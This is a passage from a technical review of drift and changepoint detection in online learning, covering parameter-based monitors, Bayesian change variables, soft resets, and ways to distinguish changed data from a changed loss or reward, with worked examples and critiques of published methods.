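The main case is a simulation of metal 3D printing, in which a laser melts steel layer by layer. A network with 796,594 parameters predicted the temperature and depth of the molten pool, and a controller used these predictions to set the laser's power. Between steps 2,000 and 2,200, the simulation gradually replaced 7.3% of the steel with another kind. The detector raised an alarm 239 steps after the change began, or about 300 steps when the controller also had to keep the depth within limits. An alarm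 triggered retraining on a batch of new data, and the new model replaced the old one only if it predicted better on further data.

| | No updating | Updating at every step | Updating after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from target temperature | 56.5 K | 43.3 K | 34.7 K |
| Steps above the depth limit | 46% | 18% | 15.5% |

These results reflect the whole procedure, including the retraining and the check on the new model, so they don't show how much the detector itself contributed. In the run without depth limits, a second alarm came at step 4,871, although the material had not changed again. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the rising nozzle, which took the model beyond the heights in its retraining data. The run with depth limits had three alarms for one change in material. Virtual drift can therefore set off this detector when the network extrapolates badly.

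### What continued training costs

If the model trains on every new observation, its parameters follow the drift and the average score returns to zero. In the swap example, plain gradient steps halve the signal for "prize" within about 126 emails at a learning rate of 0.1, and within about 13 at a learning rate of 1. The chart needs about 220 emails to reach its limit, so it would probably miss the drift at the higher rate.

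Under steady drift, the parameters settle at a constant distance behind the best ones, where the average training step equals the drift. If the best parameters move by $v$ per observation and the learning rate is $\eta$, the average score is then $v/\eta$, which depends on how fast the best parameters are moving rather than how far they have moved. The covariance matrix and the control limit were also computed for the old parameters, so they become less accurate as training continues.

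An operator could monitor a frozen copy while the live model keeps learning. This restores the fixed reference until the first drift. After that the copy is out of date and $T^2$ stays high, so the operator has to freeze a newer copy and recalibrate the detector. Chen and colleagues had to recalibrate in a simpler simulation with two abrupt changes. The first change came at step 200 and the alarm at step 207. The retrained model took over at step 356, but the detector needed 700 more steps of data and was ready only at step 1,056, so no detector would have been running if the second change had come at step 800. It came at step 1,500, and the detector caught it 13 steps later.

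The quality of the retraining also affected the next round of monitoring. With small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights, the detector raised false alarms after the second change in three of 30 runs and missed no drifts. Retraining only the last layer led to false alarms in 23 runs, and retraining the whole network made the detector miss the second change in nine. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a poor update makes the gradients more variable or leaves errors that the recalibration doesn't capture.

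## How do Bayesian online learners infer a change?

Bayesian online learners infer a change by comparing how probable the new data are under different assumptions, usually that the old posterior still applies or that it has become too confident. They need this comparison because a posterior can narrow at the same rate whether its predictions are right or wrong.

The clearest case is linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma_n^2$. Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, give the exact update as

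$$\Lambda'=\Lambda+\frac{x\,x^\top}{\sigma_n^2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The target $y$ does not appear. Consider a model with one weight, whose prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1, and let the noise variance be 0.4. After an observation with an input of 1, the posterior variance is 0.08 whether the target was 0, 2 or 200. Only the posterior mean differs, at 0, 0.4 or 40.

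The entropy therefore falls by 0.11 nats in all three cases. With an input of 2, it would have fallen by 0.35 nats. In this model, a detector that tracks only entropy could react to virtual drift, but not to real drift that leaves $P(X)$ unchanged. The KL divergence depends on the target because it includes the shift in the mean. It is 0.012 nats for a target of 0 and 0.81 nats for a target of 2.

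This independence from the target is exact only for this kind of model. In the earlier probit example the posterior variance depended slightly on the label, but it shrank for both labels. (ERICS's variances can grow after an error only because it fits them by gradient steps.)

A shrinking variance also slows adaptation. After 100 such observations, the variance in the example is 0.0038. If the true weight then jumps from 0 to 2, the posterior mean needs another 104 observations to get halfway there. Li and colleagues call this "catastrophic remembering". They drew 20 points around a line with a slope of 0.7 and then 20 around a line with a slope of −0.7. Their method adapted to the new line, but ordinary Bayesian updating did not.

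### Run lengths and resets

Bayesian online changepoint detection (BOCD; Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, the number of steps since the last change. At each step, the current run either ends with prior probability $H$ (the hazard rate), resetting the run length to zero, or continues, adding one to it (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024, *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*).

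The learner keeps a separate posterior for every possible run length, fitted only to the data since the supposed change. A new run starts from the initial prior. The weights of the run lengths follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(r_t=r+1)\propto(1-H)\,P(r_{t-1}=r)\,p(y_t\mid r),\qquad
P(r_t=0)\propto H\,p(y_t\mid\text{initial prior}).$$

Here $p(y_t\mid r)$ is the model evidence under the posterior for run length $r$. A run length gains weight when its posterior predicts the target well. The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, so practical versions keep only the $K$ most probable.

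Starting a new run discards everything learned before it. This works when a stream's segments have nothing in common, but a spam filter that has learned thousands of words shouldn't have to relearn them all because the user starts marking newsletters as spam.

### A binary change variable

Li and colleagues keep the old mean and widen the distribution around it. For each batch, a variable $s_t$ is 1 if there was a change and 0 if there wasn't. The prior for the batch is then

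$$p(\theta_t\mid s_t)=\begin{cases}\mathcal N(\mu_{t-1},\,\Sigma_{t-1}) & s_t=0\\[2pt] \mathcal N(\mu_{t-1},\,\beta^{-1}\Sigma_{t-1}) & s_t=1\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the decay constant in ERICS). Dividing every variance by $\beta$ removes the same amount of information about every weight, $-\tfrac12\ln\beta$ nats. Adding a constant to every variance would mostly erase what the learner knew best. An addition of 0.1 costs 1.20 nats for a weight with a variance of 0.01 and only 0.05 nats for one with a variance of 1. Li and colleagues found that dividing worked much better.

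The probability of a change depends on the ratio of the evidence under the two priors, together with the prior odds:

$$P(s_t=1\mid\text{data})=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid s_t=1)}{p(y_t\mid s_t=0)}+\ln\frac{P(s_t=1)}{P(s_t=0)}\right).$$

In the one-weight example, let a change widen the prior variance from 0.1 to 1, and let the prior odds be even. The predicted target is Gaussian, and its variance is the prior variance plus the noise variance. A target of 2 then gives these results:

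| | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance of the weight | 0.1 | 1 |
| Variance of the predicted target | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Evidence (density at 2) | 0.0103 | 0.0808 |
| Probability of this case | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Posterior mean | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Posterior variance | 0.080 | 0.286 |

If the learner accepts the change, its variance almost triples after the observation. An explicit change variable thus lets uncertainty rise after a surprise, which ordinary updating can't do. A target of 0.5 has a density of 0.439 without a change and 0.308 with one, so the probability of a change is only 0.41.

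These probabilities depend heavily on the prior odds. With even prior odds, a learner that declares a change whenever the probability exceeds one half will do so for any target more than 0.89 from the prediction. On stable data, this gives a false alarm rate of about 21%. With a prior change probability of 1%, the limit rises to 2.82 and the false alarm rate falls to about 7 in 100,000, but the target of 2 then gives a change probability of only 7%. These false alarm rates assume that the model is right. If the true noise variance is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the rate at the limit of 2.82 rises to about 3 in 1,000.

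The number of inferred changes also depends on $\beta$. When Li and colleagues tracked a basketball player's movements, they found more changes with a larger $\beta$, which may seem backwards because a larger $\beta$ widens the prior less at each change. In the example, $\beta=2/3$ widens the variance only from 0.1 to 0.15. The wider prior then assigns only a slightly lower probability to targets near the prediction, and a higher one to targets more than 0.72 away, so the learner can declare a change when the correction is very small.

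For very small amounts of widening, the evidence test has an exact connection with ERICS. If the new parameter distribution is a true posterior, then

$$-\frac{d}{d\beta}\ln p(y_t\mid\beta)\,\Big|_{\beta=1}=h(P_t)-h(P_{t-1})+D_{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1}).$$

The left side is the rate at which the log evidence rises as the old posterior begins to widen, and the right side is the ERICS statistic without the absolute value. In the example, this rate is 0.7 for a target of 2, so widening the old posterior by 1% raises the log evidence by about 0.007. For a target of 0 the rate is −0.1, so widening lowers the evidence. For true posteriors, then, the ERICS formula measures how widening changes the model evidence, but taking the absolute value hides whether more or less uncertainty would fit the data better.

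### Greedy search and beam search

Every batch doubles the number of possible change histories, so the learner can't keep them all. Greedy search keeps only one by computing the probability of a change at each batch, accepting whichever is more probable, change or no change, and continuing from the corresponding posterior.

Greedy search can miss a modest change that persists. Suppose all three targets in the example are 0.8. Greedy search gives change probabilities of 47%, 45% and 44%, so it never reports a change. But when the targets are considered together, a change before the first one is more likely than no change at all, with a probability of 53% after two targets and 57% after three.

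Beam search can collect such evidence because it keeps $K$ histories, each with its own posterior. At each step it extends every history with both "change" and "no change", producing $2K$ candidates. Li and colleagues found that the surviving histories tended to be nearly identical, so they added a rule to keep them diverse. The algorithm drops the worst third of the candidates, then keeps the best $K$ of the rest while ensuring that every remaining parent history has at least one descendant. In an artificial test with two jumps in a noisy average, the history with two changes was less probable at first but became the most probable at step 23 of 30.

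The published rule for ranking the histories multiplies a history's old weight by the probability of its latest decision. It omits the probability of the new data under that history, which Bayes' rule also requires. The pseudocode has the same omission.

The effect can be large. Suppose two histories have equal weight and the same variance of 0.1, but history A has a mean of 0 and history B has a mean of 2. A target of 2 arrives, exactly as B predicted. With the earlier settings, the weights of the four candidates are:

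| Candidate | Published rule | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, then a change | 44% | 8% |
| A, no change | 6% | 1% |
| B, then a change | 19% | 34% |
| B, no change | 31% | 57% |

The published rule favours A because A's poor prediction makes a change look almost certain. If the software follows the pseudocode, its most probable history may contain changes that the data don't support.

### Neural networks on shifting images

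A neural network's evidence has no closed form. Li and colleagues fit an independent Gaussian to each weight under both priors and replace the log evidence with a lower bound:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_q[\ln p(\text{data}\mid\theta)]-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term raises the bound when the fitted distribution $q$ explains the batch well, and the second lowers it as $q$ moves away from the prior. The difference between the two bounds then serves as an estimate of the log evidence ratio. This estimate can be too high or too low, because the two bounds may fall short of the true log evidence by different amounts.

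With many images and weights, the difference between the bounds was usually so large that the change probability was almost exactly 0 or 1, and one history received nearly all the weight. Li and colleagues therefore divided the difference by 20,000. With even prior odds, this moves the probabilities towards 50% without changing which side of 50% they fall on. A difference of 1,000 nats in favour of a change then gives a probability of 51% instead of almost 100%. The scaled probabilities help the learner keep several histories, but they aren't calibrated probabilities of drift.

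They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The network had four convolutional layers and an output layer, with roughly 100,000 weights. It first learned the untransformed images, then received 100 batches, each with a third of the training images. After every three batches, the team applied a new combination of rotation, shift and scaling to all the images. The labels kept their meaning, so the changes were virtual drift. They set $\beta$ to 2/3 and used even prior odds. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent.

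| Learner | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 6 histories | 69.2 | 89.6 |
| Beam search, 3 histories | 68.9 | 89.1 |
| Greedy search | 68.2 | 88.9 |
| BOCD, 3 run lengths | 67.3 | 88.8 |
| BOCD, 6 run lengths | 65.6 | 88.2 |
| Bayesian forgetting at a constant rate | 69.8 | 89.9 |
| Bayesian updating without forgetting | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| A new Bayesian network for each batch | 64.5 | 87.8 |

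Bayesian forgetting had the highest accuracy on both data sets, although it doesn't detect changes. Before every batch, it moves the posterior a fixed fraction of the way back towards the initial prior. Li and colleagues describe its results as comparable to their own and suggest that it did well because the changes came at regular intervals. Using six histories instead of greedy search raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on SVHN, but took ten hours on six graphics processors rather than five hours on two.

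Li and colleagues knew when every transformation changed, but they report only the network's accuracy, not how many of the changes the binary variable detected, how late it detected them, or how often it indicated a change between batches with the same transformation. The experiment is evidence that partial forgetting helps a network adapt, but it doesn't measure how well the method detects drift.

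### Soft parameter resets

Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, replace the yes-or-no variable with a continuous one. Before each new batch, they assume that every weight has drifted towards the distribution from which the network drew its initial weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mu_0+\gamma_t\,(\theta_t-\mu_0)+\sigma_0\sqrt{1-\gamma_t^2}\;\varepsilon.$$

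Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the initial distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. If $\gamma_t$ is 1, the weight stays the same, and if $\gamma_t$ is 0, it returns to its initial distribution. Pulling weights back is meant to counter loss of plasticity, in which networks trained on a long series of tasks often lose the ability to learn new ones. A freshly initialized network learns well, so moving the weights part of the way back can restore some of this ability without discarding everything the network has learned.

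The learner estimates $\gamma_t$ from the new batch by starting at 1 and taking one or more gradient steps towards the value that makes the new labels most probable. It then shifts the weights towards their initial mean and raises their learning rate before training on the same batch. For example, with an initial mean of 0 and $\gamma_t=0.9$, a weight of 0.8 moves to 0.72. If the weight's current standard deviation is half the initial one, its learning rate rises by 57%.

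This estimate can be sensitive to a single target, as the one-weight example shows. If the initial distribution and the current posterior both have a mean of 0, with variances of 1 and 0.1, the best value of $\gamma_t$ is 1 for a target of 0.5, 0.81 for a target of 0.9, and 0 for a target of 2. Any target further than 0.71 from the prediction lowers $\gamma_t$, and 32% of observations are that far away even on stable data. The fit uses no prior odds against a change. Starting $\gamma_t$ at 1 and taking few steps limits the overreaction, as does sharing one $\gamma_t$ across each layer, which most of the experiments did.

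Galashov and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for $\gamma_t$ from the gradients of the new batch. In this formula, $\gamma_t$ stays near 1 if the new data push the weights further from their initial values and falls if the data push them back. Large gradients also lower it. They used the gradient steps instead because the formula was unstable in practice, but the formula clarifies what $\gamma_t$ measures. A low value means that a partial return to the initial weights would improve the predictions, which does not necessarily mean that the data changed.

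The supervised tests used long series of tasks, each with 10,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Every new task either scrambled the pixels or gave the images new random labels. Soft resets had higher accuracy than fully resetting the network at each task boundary, even though only the full resets required knowing where the boundaries were. Soft resets also beat most of the other methods, including a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values. That penalty did well only when the network had enough time to memorize each task. A Bayesian version of soft resets, which tracks a variance and estimates a separate $\gamma_t$ for every weight, had the best results overall but needed more computation.

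In another series of 200 tasks, between 20% and 60% of the labels were random. Soft resets performed about the same as ordinary training on very short tasks, and their advantage grew with task length. The results are averages over three runs.

The reinforcement-learning tests used two simulated robots, Hopper and Humanoid. The agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a value function, which predicted future rewards. It trained on stored experience, and the experiments varied the number of gradient steps per simulation step. As this number rose, the advantage of soft resets over both ordinary training and five evenly spaced full resets grew. Each setting again had only three runs. The estimated $\gamma_t$ changed mostly in the value function, which Galashov and colleagues take as a sign that the value function was the main source of the non-stationarity.

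There is also some evidence that $\gamma_t$ detects changes. On the random-label tasks, which put new labels on the same images, $\gamma_t$ for the first layer dropped sharply at the task boundaries. It also dropped in a test that rearranged the images by scrambling patches instead of single pixels, but it dropped less when the patches were larger and the tasks therefore more alike. Galashov and colleagues show these patterns in plots, but they don't give a detection threshold, a delay or a false alarm rate.

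### The choices behind each method

Duran-Martin and colleagues fit more than a dozen such methods into one framework, BONE (Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments). A designer makes three modelling choices:

- the measurement model, which predicts a target from the inputs and parameters, such as a linear regression or a neural network
- the change process, such as a run length or a series of binary variables
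- the conditional prior, which specifies the parameter distribution before the next observation, given the state of the change process

A designer must also choose how to compute updates to the parameter distribution and how to weight the different possibilities for the change process. These choices are largely independent, so a designer can often fix a weakness in one method by borrowing from another. For example, BOCD's full reset comes from its conditional prior, which a designer could replace while keeping the run length.

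*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network offline to turn a robot's state and control inputs into features, then freezes it. Only a linear layer on top keeps learning, so every update and every evidence ratio has an exact formula. Other methods for large networks also restrict the posterior to the last layer. The change process and prior in *ARCADE* are much like those of Li and colleagues, with several histories kept in parallel.

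| Method | Change process | Prior after a suspected change | Possibilities kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOCD | Run length | Initial prior | All run lengths, or the best $K$ |
| Li and colleagues | Series of binary variables | Old mean, larger variance | One history, or the best $K$ |
| Soft resets | Rate $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1 | Part of the way to the initial distribution | One estimate |
| *ARCADE* | Series of binary variables | Old mean, larger variance | A small set of histories |
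| Bayesian forgetting | None | A fixed part of the way to the initial prior, at every step | One |

Repeated widening can make the variance of some weights grow without limit. If the one-weight learner widened its variance by half before every observation, the variance would settle at 0.13, because each observation narrows it again. But the weight for a word that never appears would have 58 times its original variance after ten such increases. Yadav and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of *ARCADE*'s predictions stays bounded if the features vary enough between changes to inform every weight.

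Yadav and colleagues also bound the method's regret, which is its excess loss compared with a model that knows when the changes happen. The bound grows with the logarithm of time and in proportion to the number of changes. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, and in real flights of a quadrotor that dropped a swinging load, they report more accurate predictions, faster recovery and better tracking than with competing methods. These results measure prediction and control, and don't measure false alarms. The regret bound doesn't limit the number of false alarms either, because a learner that widens its posterior needlessly may lose only a little accuracy. Because the features are frozen, the learner also can't fully adapt to a change that requires new ones.

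### Adapting well without detecting changes

The settings that give the best predictions can be implausible as descriptions of change. Li and colleagues tested a linear version of their method on about 108,000 computer programs, predicting how likely each was to be malware. Their best settings gave every program a 50% prior probability of marking a change, which implies tens of thousands of changes in under four years. Each change widened the variance by only 5% to 20%. With these settings, the change variable works as an adjustable rate of forgetting. The version with six histories had an average error of 0.116, compared with 0.117 for constant forgetting and 0.133 for updating without forgetting. On electricity prices, however, their method had an error of 0.073 and constant forgetting 0.134, so deciding when to forget can matter.

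Duran-Martin and colleagues used a small neural network to predict hourly electricity demand over 31,912 observations, including the start of the Covid lockdown in March 2020. A version of BOCD that keeps only one run length reset itself about twice a day before the lockdown and stopped resetting afterwards. It had been reacting to the daily cycle, and it missed the lockdown. Adding a constant to the variance at every step, without any detection, was among the fastest ways to adapt.

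One paper's new method combines run lengths with soft resets. It pulls the parameters back toward the prior in proportion to the probability that a change has occurred, and resets them fully if that probability is high enough. In the paper's test on 100 simulated series of connected curves, this method made the most accurate predictions but detected far fewer changes than there were. Another method, designed for connected segments, detected about the right number but predicted less accurately.

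The one-weight example suggests how a method can predict well while missing changes. With a 1% hazard rate and an initial prior variance of 1, a target of 2 gives a change probability of only 7%, so the learner reports no change. But the soft reset still raises its variance from 0.1 to 0.23, so it learns faster from the next observation. Counting reported changes would miss most of this adaptation.

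Outliers cause the opposite error, false alarms. In the one-weight example, a single target of 4 gives odds of more than 17,000 to 1 in favour of a change if the prior odds are even, because a Gaussian model can explain such a target only as a change. Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated regressions with many extreme errors and a 1% chance of a real change at each step. Standard BOCD kept resetting in response to outliers, which made its predictions worse. When they reduced the influence of observations far from the prediction, it reset less often, found the real changes more accurately and had the lowest error of the three methods they tried. Better detection did improve prediction in this case, because each false alarm had erased what the model had learned.

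## Can an alarm tell changed data from a changed objective?

An alarm based only on a model's parameters can't, in general, tell changed data from a changed objective. The objective is the loss or reward that training optimizes, and every training step depends on both the objective and the data. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell_t$ the loss and $P_t$ the joint distribution of inputs and targets, the average step is

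$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_t(\theta_t;x,y)\big].$$

If a change in $P_t$ and a change in $\ell_t$ have the same effect on this expected gradient, they have the same average effect on the parameters.

Haug and Kasneci use the word "objective" more loosely, and call the shift to a new optimum after a real drift a "change of the objective". The average loss, as a function of the parameters, does change when the data change, but the loss function itself stays the same. Changed data and a changed loss function need different repairs. The operator should retrain the model if users have changed their habits, but fix the code if someone has broken the loss function.

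### Flipped labels and a reversed loss

In the logistic spam filter, the score for word $j$ is $(y-p)\,x_j$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of spam. If every label is flipped from some day on, each $y$ becomes $1-y$ and the score becomes $(1-y-p)\,x_j$. The score is the same if the labels stay correct but a programming mistake makes training maximize the log-probability of $1-y$ instead of $y$.

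The two scores agree for every email and for any weights. An email containing only "prize", with $p=0.9$ and a true label of spam, has a score of 0.1 before either change and −0.9 after it. Two filters, one under each change, will therefore always have the same weights if they start with the same weights and receive the same emails in the same order. No function of the parameter history can tell the two cases apart, whether it uses KL divergence, entropy or the ERICS statistic. Score vectors at frozen weights can't either. The same is true of any other model with two classes, because swapping the labels inside the loss is equivalent to swapping them in the data. Haug and Kasneci's MNIST test, which made 8 the positive class instead of 3, can be described as either change.

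An operator who tracks errors as well as weights can tell the two cases apart, as long as the system records the labels separately from the loss. Both filters make the same predictions but receive opposite labels, so their error rates always add up to 100%. If the error rate was 15% before the change, it jumps to 85% when the labels flip, then falls back as the filter adapts. With the reversed loss, it starts at 15% and climbs towards 85%. If the system records only a reward of 1 or 0 for each decision, the rewards are identical too.

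Smaller changes in the data and in the objective can have the same average effect on training. In the credit card study by Zhang and colleagues, each default counted 7.5 times as much as a non-default. Doubling that weight would change the best parameters in the same way as a rise in the default rate from 1.8% to 3.5%, assuming the mix of customers stayed the same among defaulters and among non-defaulters. Individual training steps would be noisier with the doubled weight than with the higher default rate, but a detector could use this difference only if the expected amount of noise were known.

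### When only the inputs change

Virtual drift can move the best parameters of an overly simple model a long way. Suppose the target is always $y=x^2$ and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. For inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the best slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,x^2)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}=\frac{1/4-1/6}{1/12}=1.$$

For inputs on $[1,2]$, the covariance is $15/4-7/2=1/4$ and the variance is still $1/12$, so the best slope is 3. The intercept falls from −0.17 to −2.17. A detector that tracks the parameters would register a large shift, even though $P(Y\mid X)$ did not change. A detector that monitors errors would have the same problem, because the old line's mean squared error rises from 0.006 to 1.34 when the inputs move.

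According to *Models as Approximations II* (2016), the least-squares slope depends on the input distribution if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. The relation may be nonlinear even if a straight line fit well before the alarm, because *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that a line can approximate almost any smooth curve over a narrow range. For inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, the best line for $x^2$ has a slope of 1.1 and typically misses the curve by less than 0.001. If the inputs moved to between 1.5 and 1.6, the slope would be 3.1.

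If the true relation is a straight line, the best-fitting line is the same for every input distribution, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates, but the uncertainty about that line can change. Suppose $y=2x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the learner has 100 observations. The standard error of the slope is about 0.10 if the inputs cover a range of width 1, and about 1.04 if the width is 0.1. If the inputs narrowed to the smaller range, a learner that gradually forgets old data would become roughly ten times less certain about the slope, although the best slope is still 2. A detector that monitors parameter variances could then raise an alarm.

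### Tests that separate the causes

An operator can find the cause of an alarm by varying one factor at a time and holding the rest fixed. This requires inputs, labels, a copy of the parameters and the gradient for each example, all saved before the alarm. The table shows the expected results when only one factor has changed.

| What changed | Current loss on archived data | Distribution of inputs | Fresh labels for old inputs |
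|---|---|---|---|
| The loss was reversed | Different | Same | Same |
| The labels were flipped | Same | Same | Different |
| The straight-line model's inputs moved | Same | Different | Same |
| The learning rate was raised | Same | Same | Same |

To check whether the objective has changed, the operator runs the current loss function on archived data with the archived parameters. For a spam email that the archived model gives a spam probability of $p=0.9$, the original loss is 0.105 and the reversed loss is 2.303. If only the live labels have flipped, the result is still 0.105. Without random elements such as dropout, one example can be enough to show that the loss function has changed. Comparing gradients is better than comparing losses, because adding a constant to the loss changes its value but not the training. The test can miss a change that doesn't affect the archived examples or parameters,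 such as a new penalty on weights above 5 when all the archived weights are smaller. It also requires an objective that the operator can run again. If people rate the model's answers, new ratings of old answers could differ because the raters have new instructions or because their opinions have changed.

After an alarm, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking for covariate drift by comparing archived inputs with recent ones, which requires no labels. Checking each input variable separately can miss a drift. For example, "prize" and "click" could each occur in half of all emails both before and after a drift, while the share containing both rises from 25% to 40%. Even if the inputs have changed, they may not have caused the alarm, because $P(Y\mid X)$ may have changed at the same time.

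A stronger check is to reweight the archived observations so that their input distribution matches the recent one and refit the model. If the refitted parameters move about as far as the live model's did, virtual drift is enough to explain the alarm. The check fails if the old and new inputs don't overlap, for example if the old ones lie in $[0,1]$ and the new ones in $[1,2]$.

A related method, from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), looks for subgroups in which performance changed a lot, and tests separately for changes in the inputs and in $P(Y\mid X)$. It then looks for which inputs could account for the change, and flags any explanation that the data don't reject. With a small sample, it could therefore flag many wrong explanations.

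To test whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, the operator collects fresh labels for old inputs. For example, the email user could relabel 200 old "prize" emails. If she marked 90% of them as spam before and marks 80% now, the difference is nearly three standard errors. Virtual drift can't explain it because the inputs are the same.

Fresh labels are often expensive and sometimes impossible to get. A lender can't find out in 2007 whether someone who applied in 2004 would default under the new conditions. Relabelling old samples can also miss the drift. Zhang and colleagues mention that models predicting whether a patient's infection will resist an antibiotic can become outdated when new bacterial strains appear. Retesting a stored sample would only measure the old strain again. Doing without labels requires strong assumptions. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*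 (2025) discusses one method that estimates a change in performance from unlabelled data, but the method has to assume that some features don't shift, given the label and the features that do.

### Changed rewards in reinforcement learning

The distinction between changed data and a changed objective is less clear in reinforcement learning, because the agent receives the reward, which defines its objective, as data. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides changes in the environment into those that affect the input distribution, the state transitions, and the reward function.

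*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tested a detector on a changed reward and on changed observations. In the simulation, a "speaker" sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a "listener", which must move to the target. Training lasted 40,000 episodes, with one change after 20,000. In one scenario, the reward moved to the landmark farthest from the original target. In the other, the landmarks changed colour, for example from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow.

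The detector, PPR (Patterns of Past Rewards), uses only each episode's total reward, called the return. It averages the last eight returns, tracks how much this average fluctuates, and tests whether the recent fluctuations differ from earlier ones. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared it with two simpler versions. The table gives averages over three runs per scenario.

| Version | Delay after reward change (episodes) | Delay after colour change (episodes) | False alarms before the change (reward, colour) |
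|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 262 | 10.7, 8.3 |
| Averaged returns | 104 | 52 | 298.3, 300.3 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0, 0.3 |

PPR's results are nearly the same in both scenarios, so its alarms don't indicate the cause. The version with averaged returns had shorter delays, but it raised about one false alarm every 67 episodes before the change, and random alarms at that rate would produce similar delays. PPR raised a false alarm only about every 2,000 episodes, so its delays are better evidence of detection. But there were only three runs, and the delay after the reward change had a standard deviation of 196 episodes. PPR is also sensitive to its settings. It never detected the colour change when the constant that controls how quickly it responds to new fluctuations was 1 instead of 2/3.

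Observations alone may not reveal a change in reward. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent moving at random visits the same places regardless of how much reward each one gives. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own detector, which flags unfamiliar observations.

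SWOKS, a detector by Dick and colleagues, combines an agent's actions and rewards with features from inside the agent's network. It measures the distances between recent and older batches of this data and tests whether they have grown. In one experiment, the agent went twice through a series of four tasks that had the same observations and transitions but different rewards. With SWOKS, it appeared to learn all four, while a method without task detection couldn't maintain its performance. SWOKS multiplies the older distances by 1.1 to avoid false alarms. With a factor of 1.4, it misidentified the other three tasks as the first. SWOKS can't identify the cause of a change because it combines rewards, actions and network features in a single distance.

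*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) trains a model to predict both the robot's observations and its rewards. It tracks the two prediction errors separately and raises an alarm if either is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. An unusual reward error with normal observation errors would suggest a changed reward. Changed physics is harder to identify, because it can also raise the reward error by taking the robot to places where its reward predictions are poor. A single measure of reward error has the same problem. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* predicts that an abrupt real drift will raise the temporal-difference error, the gap between the expected and the obtained reward, but changed transitions can raise it too. The same ambiguity limits what the soft resets tested by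 Galashov and colleagues can reveal, since they acted mainly on the network that predicts future rewards.

*DARLING* (2026) makes the agent take random actions at regular intervals. It stores the rewards and transitions separately for each state, action and step of the episode, and runs a change detector on each history. Its alarms can therefore distinguish a change in rewards from a change in transitions. But even with only 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it has to monitor 800 reward histories and 8,000 transition histories.

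Sometimes an agent can detect a change only by deliberately probing for it. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers changes that don't affect anything the agent experiences under its current behaviour. For example, a robot that never uses its left arm can't discover a fault in it by collecting more of the same data, so it has to try the arm.

### Changed tasks in fine-tuning

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, detect changes of task while fine-tuning language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, FiUni, runs each batch through a frozen copy of the original model. In selected layers it finds the main directions in which the activations and the gradients vary, and compares them with directions stored from earlier batches. If the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$ are the $r$ main gradient directions of two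 batches, their overlap is

$$s_U=\frac1r\left\lVert U_i^\top U_j\right\rVert_F^2,$$

which is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal. FiUni computes the activation overlap in the same way and averages the two. Depending on the model, an average below 0.5 or 0.6 in two consecutive batches signals a new task, and FiUni then adds new trainable parameters.

With 32 examples per task, overlaps were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for identical or related tasks and mostly below 0.6 for unrelated ones. On a series of 15 tasks, FiUni didn't always follow the official boundaries. It kept using the Yelp parameters when the data changed from Yelp to Amazon reviews, and it added capacity in the middle of a set of film reviews. It also reacted to some task changes that barely affected the training loss. Han and colleagues regard the mismatches as sensible because reviews on two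 sites are similar tasks. But accepting them makes false alarms hard to define, and the paper mainly reports the accuracy of the whole system rather than delays or false alarm rates.

FiUni doesn't use the history of the trained parameters, so continued training doesn't shift its reference point. Its activation overlap depends only on the inputs, while its gradient overlap also depends on the labels and the loss, so reporting the two separately could help narrow down the cause of a change. But neither overlap necessarily changes when labels are flipped. In a classifier with two outputs, flipping an example's label reverses the gradient and may change its length, but the gradient stays on the same line. If the frozen model gives both answers a probability of 50%, flipping every label in a batch leaves both overlaps at exactly 1, and FiUni would treat the reversed task as the old one.

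## Why can parameter changes mislead in large networks?

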